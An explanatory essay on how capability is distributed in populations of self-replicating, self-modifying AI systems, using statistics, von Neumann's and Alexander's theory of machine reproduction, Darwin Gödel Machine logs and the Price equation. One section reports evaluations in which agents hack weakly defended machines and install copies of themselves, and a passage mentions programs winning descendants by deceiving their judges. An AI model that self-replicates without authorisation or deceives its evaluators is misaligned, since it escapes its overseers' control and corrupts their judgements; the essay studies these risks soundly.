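# How capability is distributed across populations of self-replicating, self-modifying AI systems

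## Populations, capability and the shape of a distribution

A self-replicating AI system produces running copies of itself, and a self-modifying one changes its own code, weights (the numbers a neural network acquires in training) or tools, or those of its successor. Systems that do both form a population whose members descend from one another, differ in what they can do and draw on a limited supply of computing power. Small populations of this kind already exist. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes one, the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which agents rewrite their own programs and test each new version, and the edits that work carry over to their descendants.

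When many AI systems copy and rewrite themselves, they may end up about equally capable, or a few may far exceed the rest. This difference affects how fast capability can grow. If members cluster around an average, testing a handful shows roughly what the whole population can do, and stopping any one of them changes little. If a few members are far ahead, the average is a poor guide. The next generation may descend from the leaders alone, in which case progress depends on how fast the leaders improve. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, expects AI-driven research to widen the gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind, which would make a winner-take-all outcome more likely. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the subject, treats a similar contrast as one between local and distributed intelligence explosions.

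### Origins of the idea

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the mathematician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that could far surpass any human in every intellectual activity. He reasoned that designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The term now usually means accelerating growth in capability, where improved systems make further improvements faster. Ord points out that Good's argument needs the step to repeat, with the second system building a third. This repeated process, in which each improved system helps make the next, is recursive self-improvement. Ord applies the term broadly, including to cases where humans still do almost all of the work and cases where the gains soon fizzle out.

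Farmer and Belin (1991), in *Artificial Life*, considered systems that reproduce and pass on traits to their descendants. They expected a new class of organisms, originally designed by humans, to emerge within fifty to a hundred years. John von Neumann had shown in the 1940s that a machine could in principle build a copy of itself, and computer viruses were already spreading. But a random change to a virus almost always destroyed it, and human programmers made most of the improvements. Farmer and Belin thought the organisms could take control of these changes, deliberately editing their own genomes and passing on what they had acquired. Biologists call this inheritance of acquired traits Lamarckian. It doesn't explain how giraffes got long necks, but it does describe human culture, which changes far faster than human genes do, so they expected artificial evolution to be extremely rapid.

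*Seeding the Singularity for A.I* (Kraikivski, 2019) proposes testing some of this on computers, with programs that would need to modify themselves as they take in data, acquire new skills, and replicate. Kraikivski wanted to start them at about the level of bacteria, since he doubted that growth has to wait for human-level intelligence, and to let a large population evolve independently and exchange functions. He sketched several possible growth curves, including bursts separated by stagnation, but reported no experiment. How unevenly the members of such a population would share in the growth is a separate question, and describing it requires some exact terms.

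### Capability, fitness and the parts of a system

Capability is how well a system does a stated range of tasks, on a stated scale. It differs from speed and number of copies, because a system that runs faster or in more copies gets more work done without necessarily gaining new abilities. For this reason, *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) distinguishes a speed explosion, a rapid increase in computational resources, from an intelligence explosion. It also distinguishes numerical intelligence, a score such as IQ, from what people intuitively regard as intelligence.

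Most current AI agents have two layers. The base model is the trained neural network the agent runs on. The harness is the prompts, tools and control code around it that make it an agent. Engineers also say "scaffold", and the meanings of such words have blurred, as Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) acknowledges. The two layers change at very different speeds. Ord estimates that designing a better scaffold takes seconds, designing better pretraining (the long first stage of training a base model) takes months, and designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology takes decades. The time that one round of the improvement loop takes is called its generation time.

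A lineage is a system together with all its descendants. Reproductive fitness is the number of descendants a system gets, or the computing power that goes to them. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) defines fitness as the amount of computational resource that humans choose to allocate to a program's descendants. Fitness may not match capability. A program might solve every problem on a test but have zero fitness in Harris's model because it cannot write a working successor. Another program might gain descendants by deceiving the people who judge it, without being any better at its tasks. Allocating computing power by results on a well-defined task, rather than by human impression, would tie fitness more closely to capability, though only to capability at that task.

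### Three populations

Writers on the subject use "population" for at least three different collections of AI systems, and a finding about one may not apply to another.

Variants in one improvement run share an ancestor and often a base model. The run generates them, scores them on the same test and picks some to build on. Their differences come from the edits, and the experimenter can see every variant, including the broken ones.

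Running copies of one model start with identical weights but differ in their tasks, the text in their context, their tools, their running time and the randomness in how they pick words. Making ten thousand copies multiplies the work that can be done at once without changing the underlying capability of any copy. Lo and Zhao relay OpenAI's account that roughly 10,000 agents worked concurrently on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, shared intermediate findings and reached a proposed solution in about 88 hours. It is unclear whether those agents were all copies of one model.

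Different developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train their models separately. These models form a population in a looser sense, since ideas, staff and published methods pass between firms even where no system copies itself. The released models are also a selected group, because companies have little reason to release a model that failed.

If the best variant in an improvement run solves twice as many problems as the average variant, that ratio measures how much the search's candidates vary, and a few crashed programs are enough to pull the average down. It gives no reason to expect one company to be twice as far ahead of its rivals. Inferring the spread within a run from the gap between companies is no safer, because a narrow gap between the companies' best models reflects years of imitation and similar budgets, and a single lineage improving itself in private might not face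 the same pressures.

### Mean, variance and tail

The mean of a population is its average. The variance is the average squared distance of the members from the mean, and its square root, the standard deviation, measures the spread in the original units. The tail is the part of the population far from the mean. Far outliers are very rare in a thin tail but common enough in a heavy tail to dominate the population's total.

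*Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, a survey by the physicist Mark Newman, compares human heights with city sizes, the standard example of contrasting distributions. Heights cluster around a typical value, but the populations of towns and cities do not. Three shapes describe most distributions between these two cases.

A normal distribution, the symmetric bell curve, has thin tails and tends to arise where many small independent effects add up. A lognormal distribution tends to arise where many independent effects multiply. Most members then have modest values, with a long tail of higher ones. In a power law, the probability of a value is inversely proportional to a power of that value, so the share of members above a given level falls by the same factor every time the level doubles.

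Three hypothetical populations each contain a million systems with a median score of 100. In the first, scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 25 points. In the second, scores are lognormal, and each standard deviation on the log scale doubles the score. In the third, scores follow a power law with a minimum of about 71, and the share of systems above a given score falls by a factor of four each time that score doubles.

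| | Normal | Lognormal | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems above 200 | 32 | 159,000 | 125,000 |
| Systems above 400 | 0 | 22,800 | 31,300 |
| Systems above 800 | 0 | 1,350 | 7,800 |
| Systems above 1,600 | 0 | 32 | 1,950 |
| Score that one system in a million exceeds | 219 | 2,700 | 70,700 |
| Share of the total score held by the top 1% | 1.7% | 5% | 10% |

The typical member is the same in all three columns. The best member is about twice as good as the typical member in the normal population, 27 times as good in the lognormal population and 700 times as good under the power law. This power law is fairly mild. If the share fell by a factor of only about 2.1 per doubling, the top 1% would hold roughly two thirds of the total.

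The usual summary statistics are misleading for such populations. *The Gompertz-Zipf city size distribution and urban allometry* (2026) makes this point about city populations and incomes, which a mean and standard deviation describe poorly. In the power-law column above, the variance is not finite, so the sample standard deviation tends to grow with sample size.

Lognormal and power-law distributions are hard to tell apart. Their columns look much alike up to a score of 400, and a sample of a few dozen systems would rarely include scores high enough to show the difference. *A classification of natural and social distributions Part one* (2015) reports the term "false power law" for the error of fitting a power law to the upper end of a distribution that is really lognormal. Perline, who coined the term, concluded that genuine power laws are rather rare. Claims that AI capability follows a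 power law deserve the same suspicion when they rest on the top few models.

### Why the shape depends on the scale

IQ scores follow a normal curve because test designers convert raw results to a normal distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. About two thirds of people therefore score between 85 and 115, and about 2% score above 130. The designers could have mapped the same people, in the same order, onto a heavy-tailed curve. The bell shape of IQ scores is therefore no evidence that the underlying ability clusters around an average, and a person with an IQ of 140 is not twice as intelligent as one with an IQ of 70.

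Taking logarithms has a similar effect. If the lognormal population in the table is measured in doublings from the median instead of points, a score of 200 becomes 1, 400 becomes 2 and 50 becomes −1. The new scores form a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The 32 systems that scored more than sixteen times the median are now in a thin tail, more than four standard deviations above it, though the systems themselves have not changed. The same conversion turns the power law into an exponential distribution, whose tail is much thinner than the power law's but still thicker than a normal distribution's.

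If a change of scale keeps the systems in the same order, the median system stays the same, and so does the fraction of the population that each system outperforms. The mean, variance and tails of the distribution can change. Whether a few systems are far ahead therefore depends on the scale as well as the population.

Ord finds the same difficulty in records of AI progress. A chess engine's Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic strength, defined so that the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds of one beating the other. Chess engines have improved roughly linearly in Elo, so they have improved roughly exponentially on the odds scale. A set of engines spread evenly over 800 Elo points looks compact in Elo, but the strongest is a hundred times as strong as the weakest on the odds scale.

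Many AI benchmarks add a further distortion by reporting the percentage of tasks solved, which cannot exceed 100%. No system can score twice as high as one that solves 60%, so a heavy upper tail cannot appear on such a scale even if the best systems are increasing their lead. A system that cuts its error rate from 2% to 1% raises its score only from 98% to 99%, but it now completes about twice as many tasks between errors.

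### Scales that allow "twice as capable"

Saying that one system is twice as capable as another requires a scale with a true zero and equal units, like those for length and money. Task length, output and the cost of a fixed result all meet this requirement, but each measures only part of capability.

The best-known measure of task length is the time horizon used by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Horizons can be compared as ratios because they are lengths of time, but a task that takes twice as long need not be twice as hard. Ord likens the measure to the time between failures. Even an infinite horizon would show only perfect reliability on the kinds of computer work tested, and the system might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning. The measure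 is also limited in practice because METR's tasks take humans at most 16 hours.

Output is the amount of work a system finishes in a given period. Economic models of AI research often use a version of this measure, in which total AI labour equals computing power multiplied by how efficiently the systems use it. Ord objects that growth in this total is a "labour explosion", which does not require any system to become more intelligent. Measuring output also hides the difference between a thousand mediocre attempts and one that succeeds where they all fail.

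The computing power or money a system needs to reach a fixed result, such as a given test score, also gives ratios. A system that needs half the computation is twice as efficient. This measure works well for comparing systems that can all reach the result. The comparison depends on the result chosen, because a system may need little computation for routine programming and a lot for mathematics. If it is made in money, it also changes with the price of chips. When one system reaches a result that the others cannot reach with any amount of resources, the measure gives no ratio between them.

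## How systems copy themselves and how the copies come to differ

A trained model is a file of numbers, and its harness is ordinary code. A computer can copy both exactly and check that every bit matches, so a copy is as good as the original even after thousands of generations. Biological inheritance is less exact, and a human child typically carries several dozen mutations that neither parent had.

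Exact copying adds members to a population but no new variants. Suppose five systems score 20, 40, 50, 60 and 80 on some test, and each makes nine copies of itself. The fifty systems have the same mean, 50, and the same variance as the original five. If only the best system makes nine copies, the mean rises to about 69, but the highest score is still 80. Only a system that differs from its ancestors could score higher.

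### Copying without human help

An engineer with access to the files can duplicate a model in minutes. A system acting alone also has to obtain a computer powerful enough to run the copy, get the copy working there and keep access to the machine. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published RepliBench, a benchmark that tests these skills. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that in AISI's results, two models of that period, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, did well on tasks related to obtaining computing power but were less consistent on the rest.

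AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that several of these skills are improving, but only in controlled, simplified environments. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that success rates on the institute's self-replication tests rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. AISI still considered the models unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions, partly because they struggled to get and keep access to new computing resources.

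There is less evidence on complete replication. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) describes a test that gave each system ten trials, with no human involvement during a run. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) found two studies of autonomous replication that met their criteria. The studies pointed to opposite conclusions about whether systems have this ability, so they rated the evidence "speculative". Their review covers only systems available by mid-2025.

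A newer test found much higher success rates. Palisade Research, an AI safety group, measured how often agents on a test network could break into another computer and start a working copy there. The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* reports that the success rate of leading models rose from 6% to 81% within a year. The target computers had weak defences, and the researchers told the agents which ones to attack. A security expert quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* doubted that the agents would do as well on a company network with even moderate monitoring, because each copy requires moving a conspicuously large amount of data. Palisade also published a simulation in which one model makes 13,000 copies in twelve hours. The simulation assumes unlimited targets, and Palisade presents the number as an upper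 limit.

Some of the copies in Palisade's test ran on a different base model from their parent. Closed models such as Claude and GPT can't access their own weights, so agents running on them installed Qwen, a model with openly published weights, on the target machine. The copy could therefore be far more or less capable than its parent.

The ability to replicate is also separate from any tendency to do it. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) reports that worrying behaviour was common when more than 20 agents worked on realistic tasks under operational pressure, but AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts to replicate in its own evaluations. Palisade's *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) notes that specific triggers in the test situation usually elicit such behaviour. For now, people or their software initiate nearly all copying of AI systems.

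### Where differences come from

Training usually starts from random weights and presents the data in a random order, so two runs with the same design and data end with different weights throughout. The two models tend to have similar average scores, but they may fail on different questions.

Training on different data makes copies differ more. Developers often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on a smaller, specialised dataset. Two copies of a model that are fine-tuned differently may end up with quite different skills.

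Copies with identical weights can have different tools or different notes from earlier tasks. If a system also copies its notes, its offspring start with what the parent acquired. Farmer and Belin expected artificial organisms to pass on acquired traits in this way, which is called Lamarckian inheritance.

In current experiments, deliberate self-modification mostly means edits to the harness, since retraining a base model takes far more time and money.

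| Source of difference | Size of one change | Direction | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological mutation | Usually one or a few letters of DNA | Random with respect to the organism's needs | Exact reversal is rare |
| Randomness in training | All weights differ, but average scores often stay close | None | Complete, if someone saved the old weights |
| Fine-tuning | From a slight change in style to new skills | Towards the new data | Complete, if someone saved the old weights |
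| Tools and memory | From negligible to large, with no change in weights | Depends on the user's choices and the tasks met | Usually easy, by removing the tool or the notes |
| Self-modification | From one line to a whole program | Towards what the editor judges useful | Complete, if someone saved the old version |

An AI lineage that keeps saved versions of its ancestors can return to any of them, so a bad change wastes only the time and computing power spent on it, provided that someone notices it. Such a lineage can therefore tolerate much larger and riskier changes than an organism can. In a small population of organisms that reproduces asexually, the last undamaged lineage may die out by chance and cannot be restored, so harmful mutations can accumulate, a process called Muller's ratchet.

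### Family trees on Hugging Face

Fine-tuning has left a large record of descent with modification. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) covers 1.86 million models from Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish models for others to use and alter. Many entries name the model they derive from, and the paper uses these links to draw family trees. One model from IBM has 146 recorded descendants. Of its eighteen direct descendants, thirteen are quantized versions, which store the weights with less precision so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. The other five are fine-tuned, and only two of those have descendants of their own.

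The researchers compared models by their metadata, which includes tags for licence, language and task. Models in the same family resembled each other much more than random pairs did, but siblings were on average more alike than parent and child. Random mutation would produce the opposite pattern, because two sets of independent changes separate siblings and only one separates parent and child. Siblings can be more alike only if they tend to change in the same direction.

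Individual traits show this drift too. Among about 320,000 parent–child pairs, the licence changed in 15%, and 84% of those changes go forwards along a single ordering of the twenty most common licences, which runs broadly from commercial and restrictive to permissive. The stated task changed in 23% of pairs, again mostly in one direction. Large base models often support many languages, but their descendants tend to list one or a few, usually including English. A child's documentation is about half as long as its parent's, and roughly 30% of derivative models have documentation whose wording marks it as automatically generated.

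None of these measurements concerns capability, so the study can't show whether children are better than their parents. Siblings may share tags partly because the same fine-tuning software filled them in, and two models with identical tags may perform very differently. The study is good evidence that variation among AI models has a direction, but people chose most of the changes, and the direction here comes from the habits and markets of human developers.

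### Whether a parent can make a more capable child

A factory machine is usually more complicated than the parts it makes. If all construction worked this way, each generation of machines building machines would be simpler than the last. Living things reproduce without this loss, and some lineages have become more complicated over evolutionary time. In lectures in 1949, von Neumann explained the difference with a threshold of complexity. Automata below it can build only things simpler than themselves, while a suitably arranged automaton above it can build its equal or something more complicated.

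Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine has a constructor, which builds any machine from a written description, and a copier, which duplicates descriptions. A controller runs both and attaches the duplicated description to the new machine. The parent carries a description of all three parts and uses it twice, first as instructions to follow and then as text to copy. This avoids an endless regress, since the description doesn't need to contain a description of itself.

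If someone adds the plan of another device to the description, the machine builds an offspring that includes the device and is therefore more complicated than its parent. A later change to that plan passes to all further generations, but a change to the plan of the constructor, copier or controller generally leaves the offspring unable to reproduce.

Von Neumann had no exact measure of complexity, but his argument establishes that a machine can build something more complicated than itself. It leaves open where the plan for a useful new device would come from. Finding an improvement worth adding is harder than copying on an ordinary computer, because the operating system already does most of the constructing and copying. This is why even a simple program such as a virus can reproduce.

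Samuel Alexander, a mathematical logician, reached a more pessimistic conclusion for idealised machines. In *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019), he measures a machine's intelligence by the ordinals it can name. Ordinals extend the counting numbers into the infinite. After 0, 1, 2 and so on comes ω, the first infinite ordinal, followed by ω+1, ω+2 and, much further on, ω².

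Alexander uses computer programs as names for ordinals. A program that stops without printing anything stands for 0. A program that prints the name of 0 stands for 1, one that prints the name of 1 stands for 2, and one that keeps printing the names of 0, 1, 2 and so on forever stands for ω. A program is a valid name if everything it prints is a valid name, and it stands for the smallest ordinal greater than all those its outputs stand for. A machine's level is the smallest ordinal greater than all those whose names it knows to be valid. Alexander argues that reaching higher levels takes creativity and the ability to generalise, because every fixed method of naming larger ordinals eventually reaches a limit.

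His theorem concerns a machine X that builds a machine Y, knows Y's code and knows that Y is truthful, meaning that everything Y claims to know is true. X's level must then be higher than Y's. The proof goes as follows:

1. From Y's code, X can write a program P that prints every name Y would ever declare valid.
2. Y is truthful, so everything P prints is a valid name. P is therefore a valid name too, and X knows this.
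3. P stands for the smallest ordinal above all those Y can name, which is exactly Y's level.
4. X thus knows a name for Y's level, so X's own level is higher.

No chain of machines can continue forever if each machine builds the next alone, with full knowledge of its code and truthfulness, because a sequence of ordinals can't go down forever. *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law* (Alexander, 2020) compares this result with the Knight–Darwin law, which Darwin discussed in *On the Origin of Species*. According to this law, no line of organisms can reproduce from single parents forever, and a cross with another individual is occasionally necessary.

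The theorem does not rule out a child with a higher level than its parents if two machines design it together. Suppose each machine writes part of the child's code, keeps that part secret from the other and trusts the other to be truthful. Both can then trust the child, but the proof fails at its first step because neither knows the full code. The parents must also be independent enough. If one machine built both of them alone and could work out the child's code and truthfulness from theirs, the child's level would still be below that of this common ancestor. Alexander therefore speculates that a wide variety of machines would help AI to reproduce, and that limiting the world to a single machine would constrain it.

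The theorem relies on strong assumptions. The machines know every logical consequence of what they know and have unlimited time to reason, and the parent must be certain that the child is truthful. Developers of neural networks can't establish truthfulness from the weights and have to rely on tests. The theorem doesn't cover a parent that keeps a child because it scored well on tests. It also doesn't cover a parent that copies itself exactly, because a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem prevents such a machine from knowing both its own code and its own truthfulness.

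A child may also learn from data that its parent never saw. Alexander replies that, before comparing the two, one could give the parent all the data the child has observed. But this compares the child with a parent that has more information than the one that built it.

Even where the assumptions hold, the result sets no useful limit on the number of generations. A chain that starts at ω can step down to a million and then continue for another million generations. Alexander acknowledges that the children may also be faster and better at practical problems than their parents, because the measure covers only a kind of mathematical knowledge. In his 2019 paper, he concludes that an intelligence explosion is not inevitable. That is reasonable, but the theorem gives little reason to expect practical self-improvement to stop, and records of actual modifications are better evidence about it.

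### What single modifications do

The Darwin Gödel Machine, a population of self-editing coding agents, logs its changes in detail. For most edits, a reasoning model reads the record of one task that the parent agent failed and proposes an improvement, which a coding agent then implements. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (Rong He, 2026) uses these logs to test whether the failure shown to the model affects what the edit repairs.

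The system picks one of the parent's failures at random. If the choice has no influence, the child should be as likely to solve that task as any other task its parent failed. The method follows a 1943 experiment in which Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück showed that mutations making bacteria resistant to a virus arise whether or not the virus is present.

Six runs produced 145 modifications suitable for the test. Twelve repaired the failure shown, compared with 16.4 expected by chance. The repair rate was 8.3% for that failure and 11.6% for the parent's other failures, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference from −8.2 to +2.0 percentage points. The test would probably have detected an 8-point advantage, but it could easily have missed a small one.

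In this respect the edits looked like undirected mutations, but the feedback could still have been useful. The instructions asked for general improvements, and an edit that repairs all failures equally well would show no advantage for the one that prompted it. The coding agent that implemented the proposal also never saw the failure.

Many edits broke the agent. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, 49% of attempts produced a working agent when the agents edited themselves, compared with 33% when the initial agent made all the edits. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the shares were 75% and 23%. Self-editing produced more working agents, but He found no sign that better agents made better edits.

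On SWE-bench, a typical working edit led an agent to solve about seven of 58 tasks that it had failed before, and to fail about six that it had solved. When agents edited themselves, their scores rose by an average of 1.1 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 7.2 points. Some of that spread is noise, since each agent was tested only once, and He estimates that the standard deviation without the noise is about 6.4 points. Children inherited most of the differences between their parents. If one parent scored 10 points higher than another, its child was predicted to score about 6.5 points higher than the other's child.

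In a controlled experiment on 180 reasoning questions, Qwen3-4B, a small open model, revised its own written instructions after seeing a question it had failed and the correct answer. When the starting instructions were sound, 14 of 27 revisions fixed the question shown, compared with 7.6 expected by chance, so the edits were directed at the failure. Yet only 4 of the 27 raised the overall score, which fell by 19 points on average. The revisions fixed 28% of the questions the model had previously got wrong but broke 31% of its much more numerous correct answers. Much of the damage came from rewriting a line that controlled the length and format of answers, and more lenient scoring removed about half of the loss.

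He also planted errors in the instructions, which gave many failures a common cause that an edit could remove. Of 28 revisions from this worse starting point, 21 raised the score, and the average gain across all 28 was 5.4 points. A self-modifying system may therefore improve quickly while many of its failures share a cause, then slow down once the remaining failures have little in common. The experiment can't establish this by itself, because the two starting points also differed in how much room they left for improvement.

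A second study, with an analysis plan written in advance, scored the results on new questions and prevented the editor from changing the answer format. Showing Qwen3-4B the failed question, rather than another failure of the same kind, raised the repair rate for that question by 20 points. For a second small model, Phi-4-mini, the increase was 7 points and not statistically significant. Qwen's edits to instructions that were already sound lowered the score by an average of 0.2 to 1.0 points, without the large losses seen in the first study.

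Some edits change nothing. When an agent that answers questions by writing short programs could rewrite its whole toolkit, 186 of 357 working revisions were identical to the original. Edits restricted to the faulty component changed more and produced larger gains, averaging 11.2 points, but the experimenter had used the correct code to locate the fault, which a system improving itself couldn't do.

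Measurement noise makes small effects hard to detect. Changing only the blank spaces in part of the instructions moved Phi-4-mini's score by −1.7 to +4.2 points (He). A variant that beats its parent by two or three points on a single test may therefore be no more capable.

Edits with an average effect of zero can still raise the best score in a population. In one run of the Darwin Gödel Machine, every working child replaced its parent regardless of score, and the best result rose only from 20% to 23.3% over 80 iterations. The main run kept an archive and favoured high scorers as parents, and its best agent reached 50%. In simulations of the main run where edits had an average effect of zero but the same spread as in the logs, the best agent typically reached 51%.

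## How selection moves the average and keeps most members near it

Edits that help no more often than they harm can still raise a population's average capability if the better variants leave more descendants. Population genetics, the mathematical study of how inherited traits spread, provides ways to calculate the increase. Its most general result is the Price equation, which George Price derived around 1970.

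### The Price equation

The equation compares the average of any numerical trait, such as a test score, between a generation of parents and their offspring. A parent's relative fitness, w, is the share of offspring descended from it divided by its own share of the parent generation. A system that makes up 1% of the parents and leaves 2% of the offspring has a relative fitness of 2. The average of w is always 1, because the shares in each generation add up to 100%.

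Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, derives the equation from these definitions alone:

1. Parent i makes up a share qᵢ of its generation and has the trait value zᵢ. Its offspring make up a share qᵢwᵢ of the next generation, and their average trait value is zᵢ + Δzᵢ.
2. The mean of the parents is the sum of all the qᵢzᵢ. The mean of the offspring is the sum of all the qᵢwᵢ(zᵢ + Δzᵢ).
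3. The change in the mean is therefore Σqᵢwᵢzᵢ − Σqᵢzᵢ + ΣqᵢwᵢΔzᵢ.
4. Since w averages 1, Σqᵢwᵢzᵢ − Σqᵢzᵢ is the mean of the product wz minus the product of the two means. That is the definition of the covariance of w and z.

The result is

change in the mean of z = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

where E stands for the average over all parents. Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. Cov(w, z) is the effect of selection, and it is positive when members with more of the trait leave more descendants. E(wΔz) is the effect of transmission, the average change from parent to child, with more weight on parents that have more descendants.

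The equation can't predict by itself what a population will do, because someone first has to find out who reproduces and how offspring differ from their parents. Some critics consider it empty, and Gardner relays their comparison with a footballer who says his team will win by scoring more goals than its opponents. Gardner defends the equation as a definition of selection that applies to every case. That is useful for AI because the equation makes no assumption about where differences come from, so it works equally well for random mutations, deliberate edits and a developer's choice of which model to build on. It needs a rule for assigning each offspring to a parent, which takes some care if a program combines code from two ancestors.

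### Fisher's theorem

The trait in the equation can be fitness itself. If f is a system's fitness and f̄ is the population's mean fitness, then relative fitness is f/f̄. Suppose that children are exact copies of their parents, so the transmission term is zero. Then

change in mean fitness = Cov(f/f̄, f) = Var(f)/f̄

Mean fitness therefore rises each generation by the variance in fitness divided by the mean. Harris presents this as a version of the "fundamental theorem of natural selection", which the statistician R. A. Fisher published in 1930. Variance can't be negative, so mean fitness never falls as long as copying is exact and each type's fitness stays the same.

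A population of 90 systems with a fitness of 1.0 and 10 with a fitness of 1.5 has a mean fitness of 1.05 and a variance of 0.0225. The theorem predicts that the mean will rise by 0.0225/1.05, or about 0.021, to 1.071. Counting descendants gives the same answer. The 90 systems leave 90 descendants and the 10 leave 15, so the fitter type makes up 15 of 105, or 14.3%, and the mean is 1.071.

| Generation | Share of the better type | Mean fitness | Variance in fitness |
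|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1.050 | 0.0225 |
| 1 | 14.3% | 1.071 | 0.0306 |
| 3 | 27.3% | 1.136 | 0.0496 |
| 6 | 55.9% | 1.279 | 0.0616 |
| 10 | 86.5% | 1.432 | 0.0292 |
| 15 | 98.0% | 1.490 | 0.0049 |
| 20 | 99.7% | 1.499 | 0.0007 |

The better type becomes the majority in the sixth generation. Until about then, the variance grows and progress speeds up, which could look like the start of runaway growth. Afterwards the variance shrinks because nearly all members are of the same type. The mean approaches 1.5, the fitness of the best systems at the start, and can't exceed it unless new variants appear.

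*The Price Equation Program* splits the variance in fitness into a part that children inherit from their parents and a part that comes from the environment. Only the inherited part raises the fitness of the next generation. For example, a system may receive extra computing power because it happened to get easy test questions, but its descendants will not have the same luck. If luck accounts for half the variance in fitness, the next generation gains only half as much as the theorem would otherwise predict.

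### When capability follows fitness

Fisher's theorem is about mean fitness, and mean capability may change differently. Suppose the 90 slower-copying systems all score 50 on a test and the 10 faster-copying ones score 60. The mean score then rises from 51 to about 51.4 in one generation. If the faster copiers score 40 instead, the mean score falls from 49 to about 48.6, even though mean fitness rises by the same amount as before. If both types score 50, selection leaves the mean score unchanged.

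A covariance is the product of a correlation and two standard deviations, so the effect of selection on capability is

correlation of capability with fitness × standard deviation of relative fitness × standard deviation of capability

Selection adds 1.5 points to average capability per generation when the correlation between capability and relative fitness is 0.3, the standard deviation in relative fitness is 0.5 and the standard deviation in capability is 10 points. With a perfect correlation, it would add 5 points. The correlation may be close to zero if developers give computing power to the systems that are cheapest to run or most popular with users. All three quantities must be above zero for selection to raise average capability, so even strict selection can't improve a population of equally capable systems.

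Imperfect inheritance reduces the gain further. In He's logs of the Darwin Gödel Machine, the difference in score between parents was about 65% as large among their children. If the chosen parents score 10 points above the population's average and edits have no average effect, their children should score about 6.5 points above it. This loss appears in the transmission term of the Price equation.

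### The balance between selection and damage

Most random changes to a working organism or program do harm. Suppose that 10% of the better type's children in the earlier example are damaged and have a fitness of 1.0, and that damaged lineages never recover. The better type spreads until it makes up 70% of the population, when the population's mean fitness is 1.35. At that point, selection raises the mean by 0.039 per generation and damage lowers it by the same amount. Biologists call this a mutation–selection balance.

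The severity of the damage does not affect mean fitness. If the damaged children crash at once and leave no descendants, the better type's share is 90% instead of 70%, but mean fitness is still 1.35, or 90% of the maximum. Selection removes badly damaged members immediately, while slightly damaged ones survive longer and accumulate.

At a high enough rate of damage, the better type disappears. If a third of its children are damaged and have a fitness of 1.0, the better type produces only one intact child per member (1.5 × 2/3). The damaged type produces just as many, so the better type loses its advantage even though it still has the highest fitness in the population. The rate of damage at which this happens is called an error threshold.

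Harris covers the general case of any finite number of types. In each generation, each type produces offspring equal to its abundance times its fitness, and these offspring are distributed among the types according to the probability that the parent type produces each one. If one long-run growth rate exceeds all the others, the population converges to fixed proportions of each type and grows at that rate. The rate can't exceed the fitness of the fittest type, and it is usually lower because some of that type's offspring are of other types.

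### Survival of the flattest

A lineage's success depends on its own fitness and on how well its altered descendants do. Biologists picture this as a landscape in which each location is a possible genome and the height is its fitness. Mutations move offspring to nearby locations. Most mutations from a tall, narrow peak reduce fitness sharply, while those from a lower but broader peak reduce it only slightly. At high mutation rates, lineages on the broader peak can outcompete those on the taller one, an effect called "survival of the flattest".

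Harris reviews a version of this model with an exact solution. The peak is a bell-shaped hill of height f_max in a space of d independent traits. Mutations are random steps of typical size σ in each trait, and ω is the width of the peak. The long-run growth rate is

λ = f_max × [2 / (2 + ν + √(ν² + 4ν))]^(d/2), where ν = (σ/ω)²

The factor in brackets is the penalty for mutation. It equals 1 when mutations are negligible and falls towards 0 as they become large relative to the peak.

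Suppose there are two traits. One peak has a height of 2.0 and a width of 1, and another has a height of 1.5 and a width of 5.

| Typical size of a mutation | Growth rate on the tall, narrow peak | Growth rate on the low, broad peak |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.81 | 1.47 |
| 0.36 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| 0.5 | 1.22 | 1.36 |

With small mutations, a lineage on the tall peak easily outgrows one on the broad peak. With mutations of size 0.5, the lineage on the broad peak grows about 11% faster per generation, so if the two start at equal size, it will outnumber the other by more than eight to one after 20 generations. Mutations slow growth more when there are more traits, since each trait is another way for a mutation to go wrong. With ten traits and mutations of size 0.5, the growth rate on the tall peak is only 8% of the peak's height, compared with 61% on the broad one.

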